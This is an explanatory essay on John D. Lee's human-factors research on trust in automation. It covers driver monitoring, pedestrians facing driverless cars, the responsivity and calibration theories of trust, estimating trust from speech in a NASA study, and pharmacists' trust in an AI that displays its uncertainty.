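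Lee arrived with plans for software that could detect whether a driver was paying attention. Some expensive cars already had eye trackers and other sensors, and Lee was developing algorithms to interpret the data, Knisely reports. A similar system would detect drunk drivers from their steering, lane position and gaze. The car could then warn the driver, limit its speed or switch itself off.

Lee argued for these systems by saying that driving gives people "poor feedback about whether you're driving safely or not", so they overestimate their abilities. A driver who glances at a phone for three seconds usually doesn't crash, and may conclude that doing so is safe. A car that alerted the driver to each long glance could correct this impression before a crash happened.

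In Lee's earlier experiments, people had to judge a machine, whereas this research involves a machine that detects whether a driver is drunk. It can also make mistakes, either missing a drunk driver or stopping a sober one, so a car that switches itself off needs more accurate detection than one that only gives a warning.

### From one driver to the road network

In the slides for a 2019 talk, *Trust, Control, and Communication in the Transport Network*, Lee asks how the 2004 definition of trust applies to people who never chose to use the automation. Lee calls them incidental users. For example, a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has to decide whether it will stop, with no driver to make eye contact with.

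Lee and his colleagues, including Joshua Domeyer from his laboratory, studied how a car's movement and its distance from people communicate what it is about to do. A car that slows early and stops well short of a crossing shows that it is giving way, while one that brakes late may stop just as safely but frighten the pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to design braking to communicate with pedestrians as well as to stop the car.

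Lee says people may trust a partly automated car too much, and uses the federal investigation of a fatal Tesla crash as an example. In the Washington Post's *Caution on autopilot*, Lee warns that the better the automation, "the more difficult it is to guard against these catastrophic failures", because people rely on it more.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a car's automation fails on 100 of every 10,000 trips, and watchful drivers prevent a crash in all but one of those failures. If engineers reduce the failures to two, but drivers stop watching and miss one of them, there is still one crash per 10,000 trips, even though the automation is 50 times more reliable. Better automation will still make driving safer if drivers' attention falls by less than this.

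People may also trust a driverless car too little. Lee reports that people in automated vehicles pressed the brake when there was no sign, and pressed the accelerator after the car had been slow at intersections. With Domeyer and others, Lee modelled separately how often people intervened and how far they pressed the pedal. An average would hide the difference between someone who presses lightly at every intersection and someone who presses hard only once.

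Lee and Kolodge also analysed surveys of 7,947 people in 2016 and 8,517 in 2017, which asked how much people would trust a vehicle to drive without human input and let them explain their answer. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to see which concerns were more common in each year. Answers were less favourable in 2017, and more people mentioned crashes of self-driving cars. This does not prove that the crashes lowered trust, but few respondents can have ridden in a driverless car, so most must have based their opinion on what they had heard.

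One respondent could not explain their discomfort but liked "to be in charge of the car." Lee connects this to dread risk, the psychologist Paul Slovic's term for dangers that people cannot see or control. Lee cites an estimate that such risks seem 1,000 times greater than risks people control themselves. As a remedy, he proposes letting passengers see what the car is doing and influence it.

### Chiou and Lee's case for responsivity

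Erin Chiou and Lee developed a broader theory in *Trusting Automation*, which *Human Factors* published online in 2021 and in print in 2023. They argue that matching people's trust to a machine's capability is too narrow an aim. That aim suits a supervisor who shares the machine's goal and has to decide when to use it, but more capable automation may act on its own and affect several people who want different things.

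In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (2023), Mengyao Li, a doctoral student of Lee's, gives the example of connected cars that could coordinate their routes to keep traffic moving for everyone but might make one person's journey longer. That person could know exactly how well the system works and still not want to cooperate, so better calibration would not settle the disagreement.

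Chiou and Lee analyse such cases with "situation structures", tables that show each party's choices and how each one's result depends on what the other does. They conclude, in a passage the National Academies quote, that calibration does not matter when the person and the automation perform very similarly across situations. Suppose each checks 100 bottles of pills and gets 90 right. If they get the same ten wrong, the score stays at 90 whichever one the person believes. Knowing which to believe would matter if they got different bottles wrong, because a person who always knew could then get all 100 right.

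Chiou and Lee also point out that relying on automation can make sense even when it does a job worse than the person would. A nurse might let an imperfect monitor watch a stable patient while treating one who is in danger. Whether this is wise depends on what else the nurse has to do, and comparing the nurse's trust with the monitor's accuracy leaves that out.

Chiou and Lee propose designing for responsivity instead, "the degree to which the automation effectively adapts to the person and situation". In the traffic example, a responsive car might explain why it had chosen the slower route and switch routes if the passenger was on the way to hospital. They expect responsivity to support resilience, the ability of people and machines together to cope with events nobody planned for.

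This revises Lee and See's 2004 advice, which was mainly to inform people so that they could adjust their trust. Chiou and Lee also want people to be able to change the automation's behaviour, and they think trust develops through these exchanges. The idea was not entirely new to Lee, since the 2004 review had already described trust and reliance as a feedback loop, and the 2001 paper on swarms had considered a division of work that changes as the machines adapt.

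Lee, Chiou and nine others reached a similar view in the National Academies report on human-AI teaming, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory supported. In the chapter on trust, they conclude that research has concentrated on calibrating trust so that people rely on AI appropriately, and has neglected cooperation and the organisations in which people use AI. They recommend studying how trust changes over time and spreads through networks of people and machines. They also suggest measuring distrust separately from trust, because someone who suspects that an enemy has hacked an AI may behave differently from someone who merely thinks it inaccurate. Chiou and Lee helped write the chapter, which quotes their article at length, so it is not independent support for their theory.

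### The case for calibration

The best argument for keeping calibration as the aim is that researchers can test whether a design achieves it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers' use of AI, proposes measuring appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. For example, a lawyer who accepts 81 of an AI's 90 real citations and catches eight of its ten false ones has rates of 90% and 80%. A designer can then change the display and see whether either rate improves.

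Responsivity is harder to measure. Chiou later worked on this problem with Jessica Lee (not John D. Lee). In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, they acknowledge the criticism that the relational view of trust needs a more testable form, and say they know of no instrument for assessing responsivity. They propose five preliminary criteria, including whether the machine understands its surroundings and whether it puts shared goals ahead of its partner's individual goals. They planned to turn these criteria into a scoring guide and test it with people.

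A chatbot that responds to a user's doubts with reassurance may gain the user's trust even when its answers are wrong. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that systems should help people recognise when an AI is reliable and adjust their reliance accordingly.

In practice, calibration is less exact than the lawyer example suggests. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers usually test both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by varying how good a tool is and measuring how much people use it. This method loses Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system meant to calibrate a person's trust during use. The system compared scores for the person's trust and the AI's trustworthiness, but it had no suitable action for lowering trust that was too high.

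Calibrating trust to a machine's accuracy still seems the better aim for tasks with a right answer, such as checking a citation or a bottle of pills. Chiou and Lee's theory adds the most when people and machines have conflicting goals, because accuracy does not determine whose goal should come first.

### Estimating trust from conversation

A machine has to detect a person's trust before it can adapt to it. Lee studied how to detect trust in a NASA project with Li, Isabel Erickson and Vince Cross, published in *Human Factors* in 2024 with Lee as last author. On long space missions, communication delays with Earth will make crews depend more on onboard computer agents, and measuring trust with questionnaires would interrupt their work. In the HFES interview, Lee calls this a favourite recent project.

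Li describes the experiment in the dissertation, which Lee supervised. The researchers recruited 24 people with some technical background to maintain a carbon dioxide removal system on a simulated space station. A conversational agent called Bucky recommended which procedure to run. Bucky was always right in half of the 12 tasks and right only 20% of the time in the other half. After each task, Bucky asked six questions, such as how the person felt about choosing the procedure. Participants answered aloud, then rated their trust on a 12-item questionnaire. Average trust was 5.78 out of 7 when Bucky was reliable and 4.37 when it was unreliable.

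The researchers trained machine-learning models to predict these ratings from people's words and the sound of their voices. The best model, a random forest, combined the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 71% of the variance in trust using both words and sound, compared with 34% using words alone and 32% using sound alone. The most useful predictor was how positive the words were, after accounting for negations such as "not happy". Resonances in the voice, which change with the shape of the mouth, and variation in pitch also helped.

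The models never trained and tested on the same person's speech, so they could not succeed just by recognising a familiar voice. But the 810 utterances came from only 24 people, and each person gave at most 12 trust ratings. Bucky also asked directly about its performance, which probably made opinions easier to detect than in ordinary conversation. The gap between an agent that is always right and one that is usually wrong is larger than most users would meet. A frustrated voice may also be a sign of bad advice as well as of reduced trust.

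Like Lee's 2009 plans for detecting drunk drivers, the method infers a person's state from signs the person gives without being asked. Li adapted the analysis from research by Lee's former student Anthony McDonald, who by 2023 was an assistant professor at Wisconsin and a member of Li's dissertation committee.

Li also used the experiment to study why people who use the same automation can come to trust it to very different degrees. A model based only on each person's usual level of trust explained 40% of the variance. Adding questionnaire scores for general attitudes to machines raised this to just 41%. A model that included the agent's reliability, how long people had used it and how strongly each person reacted to its reliability explained 84%. Some of that improvement comes from fitting each person's reaction separately. Even so, the result suggests that general attitudes do not explain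 much, and is consistent with the feedback loop in Lee and See's review.

### Showing pharmacists an AI's uncertainty

Lee was sixth of nine authors on *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI that checks whether a pharmacy has filled a bottle with the right drug. Thirty US pharmacists each compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images in 100 trials with an AI's help and 100 without. For half of the pharmacists, the AI only recommended accepting or rejecting the bottle. The others also saw a chart of 50 probability estimates for the drug the AI had identified. A narrow green bar indicated high confidence, and a wide spread of colours indicated uncertainty.

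The AI was right in 82 of the 100 trials. It approved 60 correct drugs and rejected 22 wrong ones, but it also rejected 16 correct drugs and approved two wrong ones. Pharmacists rated their trust after every trial.

Those who saw the chart trusted the AI more at the end, but the evidence is weak because the result was significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the chart could not lower trust. Average trust over the whole session was 76.9 out of 100 with the chart and 70.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small study.

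The chart had a clearer effect on how trust changed from trial to trial. With the chart, trust rose more when the AI approved a correct drug and fell more when it approved a wrong one, perhaps because the chart had made the AI look confident in its mistake. However, there were only two such mistakes. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose without the chart but fell with it. The chart showed a wide spread in 16 of those 22 trials, and some pharmacists said this made them doubt the AI.

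Those doubts may have been useful. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports that when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, pharmacists also rejected it in 96.1% of cases with the chart, 91.8% with the recommendation alone, and 81.2% with no AI help. The chart lowered trust in these trials, yet the pharmacists who saw it made better decisions, so a designer who looked only at trust ratings might have removed a feature that helped catch wrong drugs. Over all trials, though, pharmacists made the correct decision 94.2% of the time with the recommendation alone and 93.1% with the chart, partly because those with the chart did worse when the AI had correctly approved a drug.
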